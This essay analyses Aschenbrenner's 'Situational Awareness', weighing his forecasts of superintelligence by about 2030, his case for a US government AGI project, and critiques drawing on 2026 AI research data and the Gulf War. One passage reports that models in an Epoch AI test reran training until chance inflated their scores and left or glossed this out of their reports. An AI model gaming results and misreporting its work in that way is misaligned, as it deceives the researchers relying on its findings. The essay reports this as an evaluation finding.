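# The Case for a US Government AGI Project in "Situational Awareness"

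## The 2024 essay series and its argument in outline

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He published it online on June 4, 2024. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) calls it a "book-sized manuscript" of claims about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Aschenbrenner predicts that AI systems much smarter than any human will exist by about 2030 and will decide the military balance between states. He also predicts that the US government will take charge of building them to stay ahead of China, an effort he calls The Project.

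The series quickly reached Washington, where policymakers and national security officials passed it around, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (Goldman, 2025). Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. A longtime specialist in AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies and made it easy for outsiders to read.

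### The author and his stake

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and entered Columbia University at 15. He studied mathematics, statistics and economics, and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. (Goldman found no evidence that the foundation's staff knew of the fraud.) In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team. Labs train their chatbots partly by having people rate the answers, and the team sought a method that would still work when answers became too complicated for people to judge.

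OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information reported that the company accused him and a colleague of leaking, but the publication could not establish what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers, which was normal practice at OpenAI at the time. When he pressed the company to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the real cause was a memo in which he had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft. He had sent it to members of the board after a security incident and received a formal warning for it. He said the company told him that this warning was why he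 was being fired rather than reprimanded again. According to him, OpenAI also objected that he had told someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson said in a New York Times story that Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. Outsiders have only the two parties' accounts of why OpenAI fired him. The story, republished by The Star in Malaysia as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), did confirm part of the background, reporting that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the FBI.

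Aschenbrenner was already starting an investment firm, Situational Awareness LP, when the essays came out. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm bets on companies that gain from the growth of AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. It managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, when a spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in it. By mid-2026 the figure was well over $20 billion, as Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article. The fund had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares, and when they fell, it sold most of its stock portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter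 sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, the fund lost 67% in July but was still up 88.5% for the year through September.

The loss is little evidence about whether the forecast in the essays is right, since a fall in prices can ruin an investor who has borrowed even if his long-run view is correct. The fund does give Aschenbrenner a financial interest in his view of AI, because he gains when investors come to share it. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, pointed out in 2024 that he was "not a disinterested party". He less clearly stands to gain from The Project. He told Patel that the fund would have to "get it right on nationalization", presumably because a state takeover could hurt shareholders in the companies it owns.

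### Terms and plan of the series

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI much smarter than the best humans in nearly every field. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do AI research, he argues, hundreds of millions of copies will work on it in parallel and make a decade of progress in a year or less.

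Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. Training a model takes a huge number of specialized chips and produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model without the cost of training it, though they still need chips to run it. Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training a better model on the same hardware. Someone who steals those can build the next model as well. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend.

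Aschenbrenner (2024) divides *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* into five parts and says that each essay can stand on its own. Part I extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithms to AGI by 2027, and Part II continues to superintelligence. Part III contains four essays on the difficulties along the way: the money and electricity the computers will need, the security of the labs, the alignment of systems smarter than their makers, and the contest with China. Part IV argues for The Project, and Part V is a short afterword. Part IV takes up only pages 141 to 155 of the PDF edition because it relies on earlier arguments about military power and theft, and it adds little to persuade readers who were not convinced by those essays.

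### The premises

The following premises come mainly from the essay on China in Situational Awareness and from *IV. The Project*. Aschenbrenner does not number them.

1. Superintelligence comes soon, by about the end of the decade.
2. It decides wars. A country with a lead of a year or two, perhaps only of months, could destroy a rival's forces without heavy losses of its own, even if the rival has nuclear weapons.
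3. China can compete. It can put up power plants faster than the United States, it can make good enough chips, and it can steal the algorithmic secrets or the weights themselves.
4. Companies cannot secure the technology. Against the full effort of Chinese intelligence a private firm will probably fail, because adequate protection takes extreme vetting of staff, guarded sites and the help of US intelligence agencies.
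5. A lead buys safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to check that its systems are under control, and a country two months ahead cannot. A treaty would not provide this time, since each side would be tempted to break out of it, that is, to race ahead secretly or suddenly.
6. Only the state can command superintelligence. A chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept American military power in check for two centuries.
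7. Therefore the United States needs The Project.

The rest of the argument depends on the first two premises. If superintelligence is decades away, there is time for ordinary regulation, which Aschenbrenner grants may suit slower progress. If it is one useful military technology among many, like stealth aircraft, a country that falls behind in it can make up the difference elsewhere, and there is no reason to treat a software company as a weapons program. The second premise could be much weaker than he makes it, though, because governments would want control of superintelligence even if it only ranked with the atomic bomb and left nuclear deterrence intact.

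The claims about security and about command are separate reasons for the state to step in, and they support different conclusions. Aschenbrenner writes that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project", but weak company security implies only that the state must guard the labs. A company under government guard could still decide what to train and what to sell. Patel proposed something close to this in the interview, with several competing firms that the government would help protect and that would inform it before each large training run. To justify government command, Aschenbrenner also has to show that private command is intolerable, which is the purpose of premise 6.

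China's ability to compete mostly strengthens the case for a national project. Patel asked whether Aschenbrenner would still want one if no great power were close behind. Aschenbrenner answered that Russia, Iran and North Korea would try to steal the technology anyway. He conceded that if AGI had emerged in 2005, at the height of American dominance, there would have been "more scope for less government involvement". So the security argument requires only an adversary capable of stealing the technology, even if it is not an equal of the United States. An equal rival adds urgency and a reason to pool the labs' people and chips in one effort.

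The premise about the lead also helps rule out alternatives. Someone might agree that superintelligence is near, dangerous and a weapon, but conclude that the United States should seek a treaty or a pause. Aschenbrenner can call The Project the only acceptable course only if treaties would break down and the United States would use a lead to work on safety.

### Prediction and recommendation

In Part IV, Aschenbrenner predicts that there will be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone wants. He describes this main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He says the project might involve "literal nationalization", with researchers on the military's payroll, but need not. He expects something closer to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to government order. The labs, the cloud computing companies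 and the government might set up a joint venture, and the labs would agree, "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", to merge into it. In a footnote, he says his main version of The Project would leave an unprecedented amount in private hands compared with nuclear weapons, since private firms may make parts of those weapons but may never own a complete one. He likened the project to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which the US government backed companies to develop Covid vaccines, when he spoke to Patel.

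He also plainly recommends it. One section of the essay, headed "Why The Project is the only way", ends with the judgment that of the available options The Project "is the only sane one". He wants it to begin early, so that there are a couple of years to secure the labs and prepare officials before the intelligence explosion. He recommends it reluctantly. He writes that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology, and he told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about this case. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

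The essay therefore makes a prediction and a recommendation, which depend on different evidence. The prediction requires only that officials believe superintelligence is near and decisive, even if they are mistaken, while the recommendation depends on whether the premises are true. Proof that Washington would run such a project badly would not refute the prediction, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges in the heading "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". If the labs are still independent at the end of 2028, his prediction will have been wrong, but he might still be right about what governments should have done.

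Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to pin down because its loosest wording covers so many outcomes. He writes that superintelligence will "in some way" belong mainly to national security, which a few large defense contracts might satisfy. His more specific predictions are a better basis for judging him. He expects the leading labs to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. His wording is also inconsistent, since he keeps his distance from nationalization in the essays but said in the interview that "ideally, you nationalize early enough to lock stuff down".

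A forecast of this kind can also help bring about what it describes. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, from which Aschenbrenner came, complained to Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and admired the essays, told Goldman he worried that readers in Washington who want to speed up AI, whatever the consequences, would use the essays for that purpose whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed. This worry remains even if the main claim is descriptive, because officials may act on a prediction as readily as on advice.

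### The free world and AGI realism

Aschenbrenner uses "the free world" to mean the United States and its democratic allies, as opposed to authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party. He proposes two circles of countries, both led by the United States. The inner circle would be modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. It would include Britain because DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and the NATO countries for their industry. Members of the wider circle, which could include dictatorships, would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not building their own.

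Aschenbrenner wants democracies to lead because they allow experiment, competition and the correction of errors. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he relies on these processes rather than on trust in democracies' values. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could end these processes permanently, because a robotic army and police would never join a revolt.

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls his overall outlook "AGI realism" and presents it as a third way between two camps. The "doomers" expect AI to destroy humanity and want to halt it. He credits them with foresight but thinks their proposals are unworkable and that they give too little attention to authoritarian governments. The "e/accs" (effective accelerationists) want AI progress to go ahead unhindered. He accuses them of not believing in AGI, since they expect nothing more dangerous than good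 chatbots. He argues instead that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the risks are real but manageable if serious people take charge of them.

None of these tenets mentions a government project. In the second, he asks American labs to "put the national interest first", which they could do as private companies. A reader who thinks companies might be able to guard the technology and fit to command it can thus be an AGI realist and still reject The Project.

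## The forecast of superintelligence by 2030

Aschenbrenner's forecast has two steps, AGI by 2027 and then superintelligence. *From GPT-4 to AGI* supports the first by extrapolating trends that outsiders can partly measure. *From AGI to Superintelligence* covers the second, which is more speculative because it assumes that AI research will gain millions of new researchers almost at once, something that has never happened in any field.

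### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for gains from better algorithms. One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold increase, and half is roughly a threefold increase. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, he counts one OOM, just as if the lab had used ten times as many chips.

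The computing power behind the largest models has grown by about half an OOM a year for fifteen years, mostly because companies have spent more. Algorithms have improved at about the same rate. The best data on this come from image recognition, where the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. The research group Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

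Together these make one OOM a year. Over the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, that comes to 4 OOMs, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, about 5 OOMs, or 100,000-fold. Reaching that would require computing power to grow faster than its trend. He thought it would very likely grow by another 2 OOMs by the end of 2027, and that 3 was plausible if someone built a training cluster for $100 billion or more.

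| Growth in OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Next four years at trend rates | Aschenbrenner's forecast to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 4 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

The difference between 4 and 5 OOMs matters because he predicts another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took 4.5 to 6 OOMs. At trend rates the next jump would be smaller, so the forecast depends on either extraordinary investment or gains from another source.

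Aschenbrenner expects gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. For example, a model does better at math if it can write out its reasoning before it answers. On a set of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. With further training, tools and supporting software, it succeeded nearly 40% of the time. Aschenbrenner could not measure such gains on the same scale as the others in his forecast, but he guessed that they were roughly as large.

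He also expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents, which can carry out a project on their own. In 2024 a model could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human work. Millions of tokens would equal months of work. He expected models to learn a company's ways like a new employee and to use a computer as a person does. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could hire in place of a person.

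To forecast AGI from effective compute, Aschenbrenner has to link compute to ability, which he does by comparing models with schoolchildren. GPT-2 was like a preschooler, GPT-4 was like a smart high schooler, and another jump of that size should produce an expert. This is the weakest part of the calculation, because he measures the growth in effective compute but links it to ability only by an analogy, which he admits is flawed. Even if ability keeps rising with every OOM, going from high schooler to researcher could take twice as many OOMs as going from preschooler to high schooler. He also has to assume that training data will not run out and that unhobbling will produce reliable workers rather than better chatbots.

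Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that can fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which makes the target somewhat easier to reach. Robotics may come later, and the legal and medical professions may keep AI out for years, without affecting his argument.

Aschenbrenner once thought it odd to put so much probability on AGI arriving in a single decade. He changed his mind because he thinks the current pace of growth cannot last. Clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion are close to the most the economy can pay for, and the easy gains from specialized chips will run out. He expects about 10 orders of magnitude of growth in the 2020s and far slower progress from the early 2030s. If this burst does not produce AGI, he concedes, it "might be a long way out".

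### How automated research would speed up progress

The second step begins once AI can do AI research. Aschenbrenner expects the industry to have tens of millions of advanced chips by 2027. He calculates that if a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could do the thinking of perhaps 100 million researchers, whereas a leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred. He claims that this millionfold increase in effort would make progress ten times faster. Since algorithms have been improving by half an OOM a year, that would mean 5 OOMs in one year.

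The automated researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, which Aschenbrenner considers the most important bottleneck. He found his friend James Bradbury's version of this objection the most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the frontier labs, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on the wrong problems and do not know the labs' unpublished methods, and that automated researchers would waste less computing power. Colleagues at the labs agreed with him that a project could usually use 3 to 10 times less of it if its researchers avoided silly bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. Only the top of that range reaches the factor of ten he needs, so he also counts on tests with small models and on better intuition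 about which experiments to run.

Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures. Aschenbrenner uses an economic model in which A = E^r, where A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the total research effort so far. When AI does the research, algorithms that are ten times as efficient let the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms became 100 times as efficient in four years while a lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold, which implies an r of about 2.

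That estimate assumes that researchers produced the whole gain. On Aschenbrenner's own trend, computing power also grew a hundredfold in those four years, and if bigger experiments produced much of the improvement, extra researchers alone would produce less than the estimate implies. His fallback argument is that even if r is only 0.5, a millionfold increase in total effort would make algorithms a thousand times as efficient, a surge of 3 OOMs before progress slowed.

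Finally, some of the work may resist automation. Suppose AI did 70% of a researcher's job instantly. The other 30% would take people as long as before, so research could go at most 1/0.3, or 3.3, times as fast. A tenfold speedup takes at least 90% automation even if the AI needs no time at all. Aschenbrenner accepts the logic and gives a slower schedule to allow for it:

- In 2026/27, AI engineers with blind spots speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times.
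- In 2027/28, AI can do more than 90% of the research job, and progress is at least 3 times as fast.
- In 2028/29, progress is at least 10 times as fast and leads to superintelligence.

This schedule is more useful than the headline date for judging him, because it can fail early.

### Kannegieter's objections

In August 2024, Kannegieter disputed the first step. He thought that language models lacked several abilities a researcher needs and that more computing power would not provide them by 2027, though he allowed that new methods might.

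Kannegieter's main complaint was that models could not reason. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers had five digits. On the ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning without language, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He concluded that models matched patterns in their training data and would fail at new problems, which research largely consists of.

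This objection is much weaker now than when Aschenbrenner wrote. At that time, GPT-4 on its own could solve about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% by the spring of 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because labs now use a cleaned-up selection of the problems. The newsletter's writer, Jack Clark, also reports that most people he meets at the labs now code entirely through AI, though he is a cofounder of Anthropic and not a neutral source.

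Kannegieter's second worry was a shortage of training data. Analysts expected good public text to run out around 2028. He added that experts never write down much of what they know, so no model can learn it from the internet. Aschenbrenner had conceded "a very real chance things stall out" for lack of data, but he expected labs to get around the shortage by having models practice on problems and learn from the results, as the Go program AlphaGo had done by playing itself. Kannegieter called this faith and pointed out that Go has a clear winner while most tasks do not. Progress has not stalled so far. Kannegieter's point about tasks without clear outcomes has held up better, because much of the evidence for fast progress since then comes from tasks with clear right answers.

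Kannegieter also argued that hallucinations, false statements that models make up, would ruin automated research, since each result builds on earlier ones. Aschenbrenner hardly discussed the problem. Models in 2026 do far more useful work than Kannegieter expected, but people still have to check their findings, as Epoch AI's experiment below shows.

Kannegieter also objected more broadly to extrapolation. Deep learning had overcome many obstacles, he wrote, but others had persisted, and Aschenbrenner counted only the successes. Kannegieter cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do work such as AI research by 2060. That date now looks much too late. He argued more convincingly that even a ten-year delay would change what governments should do, because it would leave time for safety research and diplomacy.

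### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, and they think the later stages determine how fast the economy changes. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work, which took a generation. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, people adopt new tools even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They think the important thing is the power to change the world, which people also gain by using AI.

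Aschenbrenner had already accepted a good part of this. He wrote that rules might keep AI from replacing lawyers and doctors, and that people might still get haircuts as usual during the intelligence explosion. His forecast requires fast adoption only inside the AI labs, where researchers work on computers, want to automate their own jobs and don't need a regulator's permission.

Adoption elsewhere has also been quick, at least by revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that reorganizing around AI is harder and slower than buying it.

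Their argument is stronger against what Aschenbrenner expects after superintelligence arrives, because robots and new weapons require factories and physical tests. He allows a few years for robotics, but someone could accept his date for superintelligence and still think its effects outside the labs would take much longer.

### Evidence on AI research in late 2026

The best evidence on the second step comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to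 AI.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

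Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative because Anthropic said it could help competitors. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop further acceleration, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment on this question, which decides whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

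Still, the result fits Aschenbrenner's slower schedule well. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, within the range of 1.5 to 2 times that he gave for 2026/27. Other specialists expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Public models alone show the speedup less clearly. Mowshowitz grants that one could argue from their scores that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Either way, a capabilities index can show only that progress is fast, because no score on it is defined as AGI.

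*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of whether a model could do a whole research project. Epoch AI chose a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the researchers' paper to invent a method as good. Each model had 3,000 hours on advanced chips, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

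Both models failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after correcting for how much its technique slowed training. It seems to have copied older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out.

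Two newer models were probably trained on the paper, but they did not fully match its result either. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly reimplementing the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as having one. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. They tested only one invention, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

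METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible. AI that did half of the work instantly would double the pace of research, even if it could not complete any project alone. Writing code and running experiments could well make up that half. At OpenAI, agents now put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labor, whereas in June 2026 they still did less than the people did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But the tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time, which could hold progress back. These tasks may include choosing a good problem and judging honestly whether a result is real.

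### Which forecasts have come true

Several of the technical forecasts have been largely accurate. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that chatbots would become agents that plan, use computers and write large amounts of code, and they have. He also predicted an enormous investment in chips and electricity. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his infrastructure forecasts, counts over 250 gigawatts of new gas power in planning or construction in the United States. In a passage that The Free Press quotes, he wrote that machines would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025/26. That claim was vague enough to be hard to disprove, but it was bolder in 2024 than it seems now.

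He forecasts AGI by the end of 2027. A year before that date, the evidence is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, including the two models that top Epoch's capabilities index. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and reuse existing ideas. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. A drop-in remote worker would have to do much better, but models could improve a lot in a year at the current pace. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, his headline date will be wrong but his slower schedule will be roughly right.

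The tenfold acceleration and superintelligence are due later still. Aschenbrenner has not moved his date back. In a letter to his investors dated November 24, 2026, he expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina, who relies on press accounts of the letter. This matches the fast version of his 2024 forecast, in which superintelligence followed AGI by about a year. He also expects most of today's companies to lose their value along the way, and he is betting on Anthropic and robots. Because he has a financial stake, the letter is more useful as evidence of his beliefs than as a forecast.

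Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, is less certain. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gives about a 50% chance that the companies will have automated the whole AI research process, the step before superintelligence, by the end of 2028. If superintelligence can come only through automated research, the chance he gives it of arriving by that date can be no higher.

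METR's findings have led some people to expect superintelligence sooner. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is the old question about r. A doubling of the pace could lead to further acceleration or be a one-time gain from automating the easier half of the job, and the public figures for 2026 are consistent with both.

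## Whether superintelligence would decide a war

Even if superintelligence arrives on Aschenbrenner's schedule, it might not decide wars. In the China essay of Situational Awareness, he argues that a country with it would have "complete dominance" over one without it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.
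2. A lead of a few decades in military technology decides a war, as it did when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.
3. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would therefore be decisive, and if the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of months might be.

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of weapons development, the gap Aschenbrenner sees between the coalition and Iraq. But a one-year lead would equal only about 10 years and a six-month lead about 5, and a five-year gap in weapons is unlikely to make an army collapse. He therefore needs a different argument for why a lead of months would be decisive. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, or design new biological weapons,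 all before anyone has built much new hardware.

### The Gulf War

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991 and had months to dig in, but the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes the result to technology that was better but not "godlike", such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

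He leaves out the six weeks of bombing that came before the 100 hours. He also writes that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, which is probably wrong. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), Iraqi strength was much lower than first estimated, and the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theater as a whole.

Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military affairs, agrees that the result was extraordinary. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War. But he doubts better weapons alone can explain it. The two US Marine divisions fought mainly in 1960s tanks that lacked thermal sights and modern armor, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. And at the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, units with the modern M1A1 tank nearly always lose mock battles against a skilled opposing force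 simulating an army with T-72s, the tank Iraq's best units used.

Poor Iraqi soldiering does not fully explain the outcome either, because other armies have fought as badly without losing so lopsidedly. Biddle argues that the two causes multiplied each other's effects, because the coalition's technology let its well-trained troops punish Iraqi mistakes far more severely than any earlier army could have.

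The mistakes were basic. Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds were the only features on a flat desert, so the Americans could locate the tanks from thousands of meters away, and their shells went straight through the sand. Iraqi outposts failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews mistook the first explosions for another air raid and left their tanks for their shelters.

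Biddle tested this explanation with a detailed computer simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which US cavalry with 68 armored vehicles wiped out a Republican Guard brigade. Military researchers reran the simulation with different technology and levels of skill.

| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened: US technology, Iraqis badly dug in and not warned | 2 |
| Iraqis well dug in and warned | almost 50 |
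| Iraqis well dug in but not warned | 5 |
| Iraqis warned but badly dug in | about 2 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but no US thermal sights | 16 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but no US thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but a strung-out US formation | more than 25 |

In the simulation with both mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles even though they kept all their technology. Thermal sights are little use against a tank that stays below ground level until its own crew sees a target. The simulation covers only one battle and its exact numbers deserve little trust, but they fit the evidence from the Marines and the training center.

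So the Gulf War does not establish that a technological lead of 20 or 30 years is enough by itself to decide a war. A rival that hid its forces well, dispersed them and kept its communications working could inflict heavy losses on a technologically superior attacker. China has had 35 years to study the war, although The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that Chinese military documents, like many American ones, focus on technology and joint operations and overlook the importance of skill.

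Still, some of Biddle's results support Aschenbrenner's case. An Iraqi force that made one of the two mistakes was annihilated with almost as few attacker losses as one that made both. The better the attacker's technology, the closer to perfect the defense had to be. Superintelligence might also supply the skill, by spotting every badly hidden vehicle and coordinating thousands of weapons without the confusion of a human headquarters. Every human army makes mistakes by that standard. This argument is better than the one Aschenbrenner makes, which rests on technology alone.

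### From designs to weapons

Aschenbrenner assumes that the leader will have the new weapons soon after its AI has designed them. But someone has to test a weapon, build a factory to make it, train people to use it and work out how it fits with the rest of the military. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015.

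As in AI research, the steps that AI cannot shorten limit the speedup. If a new weapon normally takes ten years, and four of those years go to tests, factories and training, AI can make development at most 2.5 times as fast. A two-year lead would then be worth at most five years of progress instead of twenty. Cheap weapons take less time to develop. In Ukraine, both sides have redesigned small drones within weeks.

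The best historical evidence for slow adoption comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance of power between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He found that countries gained more by spreading a broadly useful technology through their whole economy than by dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook the other powers by training large numbers of mechanical engineers and using machine tools widely. Japan was ahead in important parts of electronics in the 1980s, but the United States gained more from computers. Ding and Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using the example of electricity, which transformed warfare slowly and largely through the industries that supply armies.

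If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a year or two at a few labs in California will not matter much. The country that puts AI to work in more factories, shipyards and army units will be stronger, even if its models are somewhat worse.

Aschenbrenner has a good reply to part of this. In Ding's cases, the scarce resource is people who know how to apply the technology, and training them takes decades. Superintelligence could apply itself, and a lab could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Aschenbrenner also expects robots to take over physical labor and build more robot factories, until the leader can produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. He admits there may be "many frictions that could slow things down", but he thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome enough of them.

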